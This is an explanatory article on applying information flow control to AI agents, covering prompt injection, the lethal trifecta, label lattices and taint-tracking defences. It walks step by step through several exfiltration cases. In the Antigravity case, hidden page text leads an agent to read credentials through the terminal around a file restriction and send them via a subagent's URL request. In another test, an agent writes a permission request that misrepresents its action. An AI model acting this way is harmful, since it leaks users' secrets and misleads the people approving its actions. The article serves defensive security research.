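# Information flow control for AI agents that read untrusted content and can reach the network

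## What agents, subagents and information flow control are

Information flow control is a branch of computer security that tracks where data goes and blocks movements that break a stated policy. Much of its theory dates from the 1970s and early 1980s, when the typical concern was a military computer with many users and several levels of secrecy. Security researchers now apply it to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. An agent may read a web page or an email that an attacker wrote, follow instructions hidden there, and send the user's private data over the network to someone with no right to it. This unauthorized transfer is usually called exfiltration.

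### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop in which it can call tools (functions such as a web search, a file reader or an email sender) and read their results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop. The software sends the model the conversation and a description of the available tools. The model outputs either a final response, which ends the loop, or a structured request for a tool call, with arguments that the model picks. If it outputs a request, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again. Only the software executes tool calls, so it can inspect a request and refuse it before it has any effect.

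*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical task in which a user asks an agent to find related work on a topic and compare it with the user's own project. The agent searches the web, downloads several papers, opens a confidential design document, extracts text from the papers and writes the comparison. By the last step, the user's request, the papers by strangers and the confidential document are all in the agent's context, which is the text the model receives when it produces its next output. Each message has a role (system, user, assistant or tool), but the software joins the messages into a single string before every query.

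The context grows with each iteration of the loop, but it must fit within the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) the model can handle in one query. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* warns that an agent making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn could use up the whole window.

### Subagents

That ceiling is one reason developers use subagents. A subagent is an agent that another agent, its parent, creates or calls to do part of a task and return the result. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each subagent has its own context window, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and set of tools. The Claude Code documentation recommends a subagent when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results, logs or file contents that the parent will not need again. The subagent reads the material and returns a summary.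 Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of an order-lookup agent that goes through a full order history and passes on only the 50 to 100 tokens the main agent needs.

Subagents can also work in parallel. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and starts three to five subagents at once. The system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. These are the vendor's own figures, for models that are now old. Less importantly, developers can run a subagent on a cheaper model or give it fewer tools than its parent.

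By default, though, Claude Code subagents inherit the main conversation's tools, apart from a list of exclusions, and a variety called a fork gets exactly the same tools as its parent. How much of the parent's context a new subagent receives is a separate design choice. A subagent that reads the web for its parent keeps the raw pages out of the parent's context, but its summary is still added to it.

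### Indirect prompt injection

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in the same context. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a website runs as a database command. In early discussions, the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that an attacker can instead plant instructions in a page or message that an application is likely to retrieve. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. They compared a model that processes retrieved text to a computer that runs whatever code it downloads.

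The exposure therefore comes from all untrusted content, meaning any text that someone other than the user or the developer could have written or altered. In the related-work task, that content includes every downloaded paper.

Databases can prevent SQL injection with prepared statements, which keep the command and the user's data apart so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no such separation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, attributes the difficulty to the input, a single stream of tokens that contains both trusted and untrusted parts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the same point when it said that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'" (quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection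 risks*).

Developers try to restore the distinction between instructions and data by training models to give priority to instructions from the right source, marking data with delimiters, and running detectors over incoming text. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes all of these as overlaying a concept of instruction and data on a technology that does not distinguish them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels useful practice but not a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have consistently got past explicit delimiters, and conjectures that they always will. The conjecture is unproven, though the record so far supports it.

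*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compared how Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, represents instruction texts and user texts at different layers. The statistical distance between the two groups was about 0.61 at the input, rose to about 0.91 at layer 8, and then fell steadily until layer 31, the last layer measured. So the model partly separates the two kinds of text, then loses some of that separation before it produces output. These results come from one small model in compressed form, and the distance does not measure how often an injected instruction would succeed.

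Models often ignore planted instructions, and training can make them ignore more, but they don't do so reliably when an attacker can keep rewording the attempt. In security, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate powers that an attacker induces to use them on the attacker's behalf. The NCSC suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". If the confusion is inherent, it makes sense to focus on what powers the model has.

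### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offered a simple test of which powers are dangerous together. An agent is open to data theft if it combines:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

The third includes any tool that makes a web request, even one meant only to load an image, and any link that the user clicks. Security engineers use the word egress for outbound network traffic, and by extension for any channel through which an agent can send data out.

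A single product can supply all three. Willison's example is a GitHub connector for agents that could read public issues, which anyone can file, open private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes). Even with the connector working as designed, text from a stranger's public issue could enter the agent's context and steer it to copy private material into a pull request that the stranger could read.

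Willison lists seventeen reports of this kind of exploit between April 2023 and June 2025, against products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which the data left, but did not make the models immune. Willison also dismisses filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. He concludes that users who mix and match tools can stay safe only by never combining all three.

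This seems right as a warning, but it is blunt as a design rule because much useful work needs all three. The related-work task, for example, requires a confidential document, strangers' papers and a connection to the web. Whether a web request in that task is harmless depends on what the request contains, which a list of the agent's capabilities doesn't show.

### From access control to information flow

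The standard protection for private data is access control, which restricts who may open a file or reach a server but does not control where the contents go afterwards. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) explains why stricter access rules cannot fix this. To keep a file confidential through access control alone, its owner would have to grant access only to programs that will not leak it, and access control cannot identify those programs.

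Kim and colleagues show the same gap in an agent's network settings. Fetching an address on a public site is normally fine, but if the address contains confidential data, the request delivers that data to whoever runs the site. An allowlist is a list of the only destinations or actions that a system permits. Leaving the site off the list would stop the leak but also block legitimate requests.

Information flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label over to whatever the system derives from that data, and compares the label with the destination before deciding whether the data may move there. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) supplied the mathematics. The model has a set of security classes (the labels) and a relation A → B, meaning that information in class A may flow into class B. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause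 a flow that violates the relation.

Denning derived the properties of this relation by requiring the rules to be consistent. If they let data move from A to B and from B to C, they must also let it move from A to C, because otherwise anyone could produce the forbidden flow by combining the two permitted ones. As a result, a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is, so a monitor can check one step at a time. The classes need not form a single order from public to top secret. In a system that holds medical and financial records, neither kind outranks the other, and a file that combines them may flow only to places cleared for both.

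The class of such a combination is the join of the two original classes. Formally the join, written A ⊔ B, is the least upper bound: both A and B may flow into it, and it may flow into any class that accepts both A and B. It is the least restrictive label that still respects both originals. Costa and colleagues give a small example with labels that list authorised readers. If users A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a text derived from both:

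{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A set of classes ordered in this way, with a join for every pair, is (near enough) what mathematicians call a lattice.

### Confidentiality and integrity

Confidentiality concerns who may read a piece of data. Agents also raise the question of integrity, which concerns who may have influenced the data. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that persist across queries, traces the two to separate models from the 1970s. Under the Bell–LaPadula model, sensitive data must not flow to unauthorised destinations. Under the Biba model, low-integrity data must not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs. Sabelfeld and Myers describe integrity as the dual of confidentiality, concerned with inappropriate sources rather than inappropriate destinations.

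The answers are independent, so even the simplest scheme has four labels. The examples below use Costa and colleagues' scheme.

| Label | Example | May outsiders receive it? | May it steer a consequential action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, public | The developer's and user's instructions, by default | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted, secret | A result from a company database | No | Yes |
| Untrusted, public | A result from a web search | Yes | No |
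| Untrusted, secret | A summary of the database result and the web result together | No | No |

The last row is the join of the two rows above it. A company record is safe to act on and a web page is safe to send out, but a text made from both is not safe for either use. An agent's context is like the last row once the agent has read both a company record and a web page.

### Noninterference

Labels and joins describe a mechanism. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined a goal that such a mechanism might achieve. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group can see. To state it exactly, let w be any sequence of commands by any users, and let out(u, w) be what user u sees after it. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every w and every u in G′,

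out(u, w) = out(u, w with all of G's commands deleted).

If the first group's actions were removed from the history, the second group would see no difference. For programs, this usually means that an observer sees no difference between two runs that differ only in their secret input.

This standard is very demanding because information can travel without anyone copying it. Denning's example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b starts out nonzero. Anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Denning called this an implicit flow, and a direct copy an explicit flow. An agent produces implicit flows all the time, because it reads private documents and chooses its next tool calls partly based on their contents.

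Costa and colleagues concluded that full noninterference would be too restrictive for agents, because it would essentially forbid any tool call with publicly visible effects once the agent had called a tool that might read a secret. Their system enforces a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data but not implicit ones. An attacker who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the private data. Their model also excludes signals such as timing and the length of network packets.

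## Tracing how private data can leave through a subagent

A flow rule can only block a path that somebody knows about. People who design or evaluate an agent system therefore start by listing the private data the system can read, the text that can influence it, and every way it can send data out. The lists should cover the main agent and all its subagents together, because agents pass data and instructions to one another.

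### What belongs on the lists

Private data includes much more than files. In January 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, based on tests of several browsers with built-in agents. The agents automatically reused the user's cookies (the small records that keep a person logged in to a website), so they could read any account the user had open. They could also use browsing history and personalised search results. A search for nearby restaurants, for example, reveals roughly where the user is.

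Trail of Bits counts any tool that adds arbitrary data to the conversation as a source of influence, including one that attaches a PDF. A single source can belong on two lists. In one test, the firm sent a user an Instagram direct message containing instructions. When the user asked the agent to summarize the page or the latest message, the agent followed those instructions and collected contact names or pieces of other messages from the same site.

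Agents that coordinate in public can also be influenced there. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found 178 GitHub projects that direct or coordinate their own agents through hidden notes in public discussion threads. Anyone who can comment can post a similar note, and in 10 of the projects some notes record an approval or a skipped check. Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a project's real notes, and they did not audit whether the agents check who wrote a note.

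The list of exits is probably the hardest to complete. Trail of Bits counts every tool that can make a web request as an exit, and also tools that only interact with a page, because it holds that side channels always exist. In its tests, agents without unrestricted web access still leaked data, for example through a search engine.

### Why splitting the properties between agents fails

Willison's test is whether a single agent has all three dangerous properties: private data, untrusted content and external communication. A developer might try to pass it by giving each property to a different agent. Suppose agent A reads web pages, agent B reads private files and agent C sends web requests. If A passes a summary to B, an instruction on a web page can reach B inside the summary. If B then passes text to C, the private files can reach the network inside that text. By Denning's consistency rule,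 a system that permits both steps also permits the whole path from A to C.

For private data to leak through a subagent, the attacker's influence must reach an agent that handles the data, and the data must reach an exit. Separating the agents protects the data only if it breaks one of these two connections, which it doesn't do if the agents exchange free text along both.

The attacker also does not have to fool every agent, because C can do exactly what B asks without receiving the attacker's text. Someone who reviewed C alone would find an agent that reads no private files or untrusted web pages and follows instructions only from its parent.

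### The Google Antigravity case

In November 2025 Google released Antigravity, a code editor with built-in agents that run on its Gemini models. About a week later, a company that assesses the security of AI products demonstrated a leak through one of its subagents. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a user who wants to add an Oracle accounting feature to an application and gives the main agent the address of a guide found online. The data then moved in four steps:

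1. **From the web page to the main agent.** The agent opened the guide, which contained instructions in type too small for a person to notice.
2. **From the user's files to the main agent.** Following those instructions, the agent collected pieces of the user's code and the credentials for a cloud account.
3. **From the main agent to the subagent.** The agent composed a web address that contained the collected data and told a browser subagent to open it.
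4. **From the subagent to the attacker.** The subagent opened the address. The request went to a public service that records incoming requests, where the attacker could read it.

The browser subagent needed no access to the user's files, because its parent had put the data in the task itself.

Three settings might have stopped this. The first, on by default, bars Antigravity's agent from reading files listed in the project's .gitignore. Developers use .gitignore to keep files out of their shared code, and it often lists the file that holds credentials. The built-in file reader refused to open that file, but the agent then read it through the terminal, which the restriction did not cover.

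The second was an allowlist that limited which sites the subagent's browser could open, but Google's default list included the request-recording service. Anyone can create an address on that service and see what is sent to it, so allowing the site let the subagent send data to any attacker who used it.

The third was human approval. Under the recommended settings, which PromptArmor accepted during setup, the agent decided when a person should review its plans and terminal commands. The attacker's text had already influenced the agent when it made that decision. Users could have watched the agent and stopped it, but Antigravity also lets them run several agents in the background, and PromptArmor thought it very unlikely that people would check every action.

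Removing the browser subagent alone would have left the product open to data theft. The attack required the user to have turned on the browser tools, but PromptArmor found three other ways to get data out that did not need them. *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, describes two ways the main agent could send data out on its own, by using a tool that fetches web addresses and by displaying images in the chat. The main agent therefore had all three dangerous properties without the subagent.

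### Trust zones and violations

Trail of Bits offers a vocabulary for cases like this. It divides a browser with a built-in agent into four trust zones, which are areas that data should not move between without control:

- the chat context, which covers the agent loop, the conversation history and the agent's local state;
- third-party servers, chiefly those of the company that runs the model;
- browsing origins, meaning each website the user deals with, together with the user's private data there;
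- the external network, including attackers' sites and documents.

It then names four classes of violation according to which way the data moves. They describe most of the Antigravity case.

| Class | Movement of data | In the Antigravity case |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted data enters the chat context | The guide's instructions entered the main agent's context |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | Sensitive data enters the chat context from a browsing origin | Code and credentials entered the main agent's context, though from the user's computer and not from a website |
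| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | Data from the chat context changes something in a browsing origin | Did not occur |
| CTX_OUT ("context out") | Data from the chat context leaves in an external request | The subagent opened the address that contained the data |

The danger depends on which data movements are combined. INJECTION alone made one agent give false answers. With REV_CTX_IN added, an agent silently logged the user in to an attacker-controlled account, where the user might then have entered private information. INJECTION with CTX_OUT leaks whatever is already in the conversation. Adding CTX_IN lets the attacker have the agent fetch private data first. This last combination is Willison's trifecta, described in terms of data movements instead of an agent's capabilities.

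The scheme has only one chat context, but Antigravity had at least two, and no class covers the step from the main agent to the subagent. The case fits only if both contexts count as a single zone, which means assessing the whole tree of agents at once. The scheme does draw attention to a flow that needs no attacker. When a third party runs the model, any private data the agent reads also goes to that company's servers.

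For now, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. This prevents CTX_IN and REV_CTX_IN, but it also stops the agent from working in the user's accounts. In the longer term, the firm proposes extending to agents the same-origin policy, which keeps one website's scripts away from another site's data. It did not name the browsers it tested because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure (reporting a flaw privately and agreeing when to publish it), so outsiders can't check which of them have fixed the flaws.

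### Google's response and later changes

Antigravity showed new users a warning about the risk of data exfiltration on first opening. PromptArmor did not report its findings privately first because it took this warning as evidence that Google already knew of the problem. Willison (2025) noted in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* that Google's page for bug hunters listed data theft and code execution through the browser agent as known issues. Google said it was working on fixes and would not pay rewards for reports of these issues. Another researcher, who had reported a leak through images, said Google classed it as intended behaviour. Some of the flaws predated Antigravity. Rehberger had reported them in May 2025 to Windsurf, whose code Google licensed for the product.

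Google has since added stronger protections, including Secure Mode, which runs the agent's commands in a sandbox (an isolated environment), limits network access and stops the agent from writing code outside the project's directory. Secure Mode had a gap much like the one in the file restriction. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* reports that the security company Pillar Security found that a built-in file-search tool ran before Secure Mode could check it, so an attacker could use the tool to run commands on the user's machine. Pillar reported the flaw on January 6, 2026, and Google fixed it on February 28.

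Google also changed the browser's controls. *Allowlist / Denylist*, part of Antigravity's documentation, describes a list of dangerous sites that Google maintains on its server and an allowlist on the user's computer. If the browser cannot reach Google's server, it refuses access. The allowlist's default entries are now optional.

The defaults still appear to be permissive. Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings*, whose settings have the same names as Antigravity's, gives "Always proceed" as the default for terminal commands and lists the sandbox as disabled. Administrators can restrict the browser to chosen addresses. The blogger DeepakNess tried the sandbox but turned it off because it kept asking for the same administrator command.

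In June 2026, private data could still leave Antigravity by another route. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026), a report for the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, describes a test in which the agent read a web page whose instructions led it to take a key from the computer's settings and put it in the address of an image. The chat window then requested the image, which sent the key to the attacker's server. Antigravity asked the user for permission, but the agent wrote the request, which described the action as creating a harmless debugging aid and showed neither the command nor the destination. The user agreed. In PromptArmor's test, by contrast, the agent had decided whether to ask at all.

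It is unclear whether Google has closed the original path. Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which summarizes Google's notes, lists a new permissions picker in October 2026. In November, Google began requiring the browser agent to ask before it downloads a file, but this does not restrict what the agent sends out. The summaries for those weeks list no fix for the chain that PromptArmor demonstrated.

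### Other disclosures in 2026

Amazon's code editor Kiro had a similar weakness, although the editor itself sent the data, not a subagent. ClawBeat's *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) summarises findings by the security company Mindgard. The user had to open a malicious project and send the agent any message. Text in the project then led the agent to read private information and write it into the editor's configuration, and a feature of the editor sent it over the network. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.140. A list of the ways data can leave that included only the agent's own network tools would have missed this one, because the agent only wrote to a file.

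In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* that someone with a single edit permission could create a rogue agent in Google's AI platform, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project. On such a platform, mapping one agent and all its subagents may not be enough, because an unrelated agent in the project could provide the missing property.

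An attacker may not need prompt injection to act through an agent. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Claude started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but did not check that the click was real. Any other extension in the browser could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, this happened silently. A list of things that can influence the agent should therefore include other extensions, even though they supply no text for the agent to read.

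A fourth disclosure, Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, shows how a public GitHub issue led to editing rights over a Google cloud project. The issue reached an agent that processes reports for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. A leaked credentials file and a faulty tool allowlist then made it possible to gain those rights.

### How common injections are in real content

Researchers carried out all of these attacks to show they were possible. Separate studies have looked for instructions that other people planted in public content.

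*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest academic search of the web for prompt injections. It covered 1.2 billion addresses, about half of one monthly snapshot from the public archive Common Crawl. The researchers searched for 3,963 typical phrases, checked the matches, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight affected pages per million addresses. They also searched two other sources specifically for injections, which brought the total to 15,387.

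Only 13 of these tried to extract data. Nine asked for the system prompt, and four sought other secrets. More than half of the total tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce garbage. Thousands of others tried to protect a site's content from AI or to detect automated visitors.

GitHub is a more likely place to find theft, because agents there read strangers' text and often hold valuable credentials. Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items, and 19 were attempts to steal secrets. Four were in the Gemini CLI project.

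These attackers chose their targets. Twenty-four of the 43 attacks addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by studying the project's setup. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a prominent project whose agent reads every new issue. Some of the attacks may have been security research, since six sent data to services that researchers favour for testing. Nakibly and Babo still counted those six because such services can receive real secrets.

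Both counts are lower bounds. Khodayari and colleagues could find only injections that used one of the phrases they searched for. Nakibly and Babo looked only for hidden text, so they missed instructions in plain view. Neither study covered private email or company documents, where an attacker might expect to find an agent with more access.

Most of the injections would probably fail against a given model. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages that contained injections. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None of the attacks succeeded after the researchers removed the hidden comments.

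Google searched several Common Crawl snapshots and found a small number of attempts to steal data, mostly crude. Detections in its malicious category, which also includes attempts to destroy files, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no absolute numbers, so the size of the increase is hard to judge. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports injections on live malicious sites, including a scam page with hidden text meant to get it past an AI advertising reviewer. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a deployed reviewer.

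There is also some evidence of a market for injection tools. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reported that the security company Proofpoint had seen criminals develop and advertise them on closed forums. These advertisements show that sellers expect buyers, but not that the tools work.

This evidence does not show how often anyone has stolen data through an agent. The demonstrations show that particular products would have leaked data, and the surveys count planted instructions rather than victims. A theft could also go unnoticed, because in the Antigravity case the data left in an ordinary page request from a browser that the user had chosen to enable.

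## Labelling data and checking each tool call

Antigravity's page request was a leak because of where the text in the address had come from. Labels record this origin, which a basic agent loop does not. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how to attach labels to the data an agent takes in, carry them forward and check them before each tool call. Ordinary code does the checking, so an attacker who fools the model must still get past the check.

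### Where labels come from

A confidentiality label can list the people who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label can list the people who may have written to it. When an agent combines two documents, Costa and colleagues take the intersection of the readers but the union of the writers, because anyone who influenced either document may have influenced the result:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

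Their tests and Microsoft's prototypes simplify the integrity label to two values, trusted and untrusted.

The tool that fetches the data usually attaches the label. For an email, Costa and colleagues treat the sender and recipients as its readers. This is an approximation, because a recipient may have shared the message more widely. Parts of one result can carry different labels. For instance, mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so an agent might trust the address but not the body of the email.

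Microsoft labels GitHub files and issues by repository. Anything from a public repository is labelled public and untrusted, and anything from a private one is labelled private and trusted. This rule is easy to apply, but it labels as trusted anything that someone with write access adds to a private repository, including text pasted from outside.

A wrong label can make every later check wrong. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after an injection detector has passed it, but they warn that this can weaken the guarantee because detectors miss some attacks.

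### The taint-tracking loop

Taint tracking means carrying labels from data to everything derived from it. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, adds it to the ordinary agent loop. In the basic version, the software stores the conversation together with a single label, ℓ, that covers all of it. The label starts as trusted and public. Each turn then goes as follows:

1. A new message arrives with its own label, m. The software adds the message to the conversation and replaces ℓ with ℓ ⊔ m.
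2. The software sends the conversation to the model and gives the model's output the label ℓ.
3. If the output is a tool call, the choice of tool and each of the arguments take the label ℓ.
4. The software compares these labels with a policy. If the call breaks the policy, the tool does not run.
5. If the call passes, the tool runs, and its result becomes the next message.

The label on the result is the join of everything that could have affected it. For a tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ that may read stored items x₁ to xₖ,

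label(result) = label(f) ⊔ label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₖ)

The software puts the same label on any stored data that the tool may have changed. If the agent reads a web page and saves notes about it, the notes are labelled untrusted, and opening them later makes the context untrusted again.

The second step treats every part of the context as having affected the model's output, because Costa and colleagues had no precise way to trace which parts did. A paraphrase of an untrusted page is therefore as untrusted as the page.

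### The two policies

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for the check in step 4. The first concerns integrity. A consequential action, such as a bank transfer, may go ahead only if the combined label of the call is trusted, whatever its confidentiality:

label(f) ⊔ label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) = (trusted, any)

The second concerns confidentiality. Let S be the people allowed to read the data in an argument, and let R be the people who would receive it, such as the recipients of an email or the members of a group chat. The call may go ahead only if every recipient is an authorised reader:

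R ⊆ S

Developers can apply these policies separately or combine them. For a tool that sends data out, the results differ as follows.

| Requirement | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted context | Untrusted text cannot cause or shape the call | The agent sends private data to the wrong person by mistake |
| Authorised recipients | Nobody receives data that they may not read | An attacker steers the agent into sending a misleading message to people who may read its contents |
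| Both | Untrusted text cannot cause the call, and nobody receives data that they may not read | The agent makes a mistake that breaks neither rule |
| Either one | Untrusted text cannot cause a leak | The agent leaks data by mistake in a trusted context, or an attacker steers messages to authorised readers |

The recipients policy limits the damage from prompt injection but does not prevent it on its own. An injected instruction could still make the agent delete files, for example, because deleting a file sends no data to anyone.

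The trusted-context policy alone gives a property called robust declassification. Declassification means releasing data to people whom its label excludes. Under this policy, the agent can still declassify data, but only when no untrusted text has influenced it, so Costa and colleagues assume that the release is intentional. That assumption seems reasonable when the user has named the recipient, but less so when the model has guessed an address.

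*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets some sending tools run if they meet either policy. Meeting one is enough to stop data theft by prompt injection, because once an agent has read untrusted text, it can send data only to people who may already read it.

FIDES normally checks only tool calls, on the assumption that replies to the user are harmless. But a reply can leak data if the chat window loads images from the web, as Antigravity's did when it sent a key to an attacker's server. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES can also check replies, and Microsoft suggests treating any link to a host outside an approved list as a public channel.

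### A GitHub issue and a sales email

Microsoft's first example resembles the GitHub exploit that Willison described. A stranger opens an issue in a public repository and asks for information from a private one. A user with access to both repositories then tells an agent to handle the issue. The context's label changes at each step.

| Step | Label from the source | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
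| The user asks the agent to handle the issue | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The agent reads the issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| The agent reads the private code | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private |
| The agent tries to post a public comment | None, because the check blocks the call | Untrusted, private |

Even if the stranger's request fools the model into reading the private code, the agent cannot publish what it read. An agent that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, can finish its task without interruption.

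The second example has no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. An agent that reads both emails might helpfully answer Marco's question. The readers of its reply, however, are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in the set, so the agent cannot send the reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on the original email, the set would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send it.

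Priya is not in the set {Alex} either, so the agent could not answer her email on its own, even if the reply used nothing from Marco's.

### Over-tainting

This problem, often called over-tainting or label creep, arises because a join is at least as restrictive as every label that went into it, so the context's label can never become less strict. After one untrusted search result, the basic loop blocks every consequential action for the rest of the run, including actions that the user explicitly requested.

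Some researchers have tried to carry labels forward more selectively. Costa and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Siddiqui and others that identifies which messages influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response is about as useful as the first and needs only the labels of those messages. The RTBAS system uses the model's attention patterns, or a second model as a judge, to decide which labels to pass on.

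Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) also raises the possibility of labelling individual messages and letting the labels expire when the software condenses a long conversation. Letting them expire would need care, because the condensed version can repeat untrusted content.

FIDES itself takes another approach and can keep untrusted results out of the context altogether, in variables that the planning model does not see.

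### What explicit secrecy leaves open

Conservative labels still do not stop every leak, because the loop that Costa and colleagues built enforces explicit secrecy and not noninterference. The exact definition is as follows. Write d₁ =ₗ d₂ if two versions of the stored data agree on everything public, though their secrets may differ. Let g be the combined effect on the stored data of the tool calls that the agent made in a particular run. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every such pair,

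if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

This means that repeating exactly the same calls with different secrets would leave everything public unchanged. Noninterference is stricter because it requires the same result even when the agent is run again on the different secrets and might choose different calls.

The two definitions differ in whether they cover information revealed by the agent's choice of tool calls. Suppose an agent reads a medical report and, only if the news is bad, calls a tool that marks the user as unavailable on a public calendar. The call contains no text from the report and, once made, has the same effect whatever the report says, so explicit secrecy holds. But anyone who sees the calendar and knows the agent does this can guess whether the news was bad.

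Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a similar leak in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. An agent deleted records from a shared page, and its choice of which to delete revealed which of the remaining records were genuine. A label check could stop such a leak only if it treated deletions as a way of sending data.

Labels do not record timing either, so an observer may learn something about files from how long an agent takes to process them. The proof also assumes that the language model always gives the same output for the same input, but deployed models often do not.

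Costa and colleagues point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on phones, made the same compromise. The compromise makes sense when an attacker wants a password or a document, since copying text is much faster than inferring it from an agent's behaviour. It gives weaker protection to a secret with only two possible values, such as whether a company will accept an offer.

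### NeuroTaint and hidden influence

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that systems like FIDES also miss much of the influence that untrusted data has on an agent. They describe three routes:

- The model paraphrases the data, so that none of the original wording survives.
- The data changes which tool the agent calls but does not appear in the call.
- The agent saves the data to memory and uses it days later, in a session that has no record of its origin.

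The NeuroTaint system searches for all three in an agent's logs after the run. It builds a graph that connects each source of untrusted data to later tool calls, and saves these connections with anything the agent stores in memory. It first checks the arguments of each sensitive call for a unique marker that NeuroTaint added to the source, wording that overlaps with the source, or a meaning similar to that of the whole source or one passage. If it finds none of these, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained something neutral.

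Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios that they built across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, by design, untrusted data influenced a sensitive call. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these 200 and raised 16 false alarms, while the version of FIDES used for comparison detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522 on F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. NeuroTaint's audit added about a quarter of a second per run.

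They had to build their own test partly because they knew of no benchmark that labels this kind of influence. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found no benchmark in their catalogue that covers the whole chain from source to outcome. NeuroTaint and the FIDES baseline scored almost the same on InjecAgent, an existing benchmark of unsafe actions.

The comparison provides little evidence about the loop that Costa and colleagues describe, because the baseline looked for known paths from a source tool to a sensitive tool. In the conservative loop, the label covers the entire context, so it still applies however thoroughly the model rewrites a page. The choice of tool carries the label too. If a web page persuades the agent to call a different tool, that call is untrusted, and the integrity policy blocks it if it is consequential.

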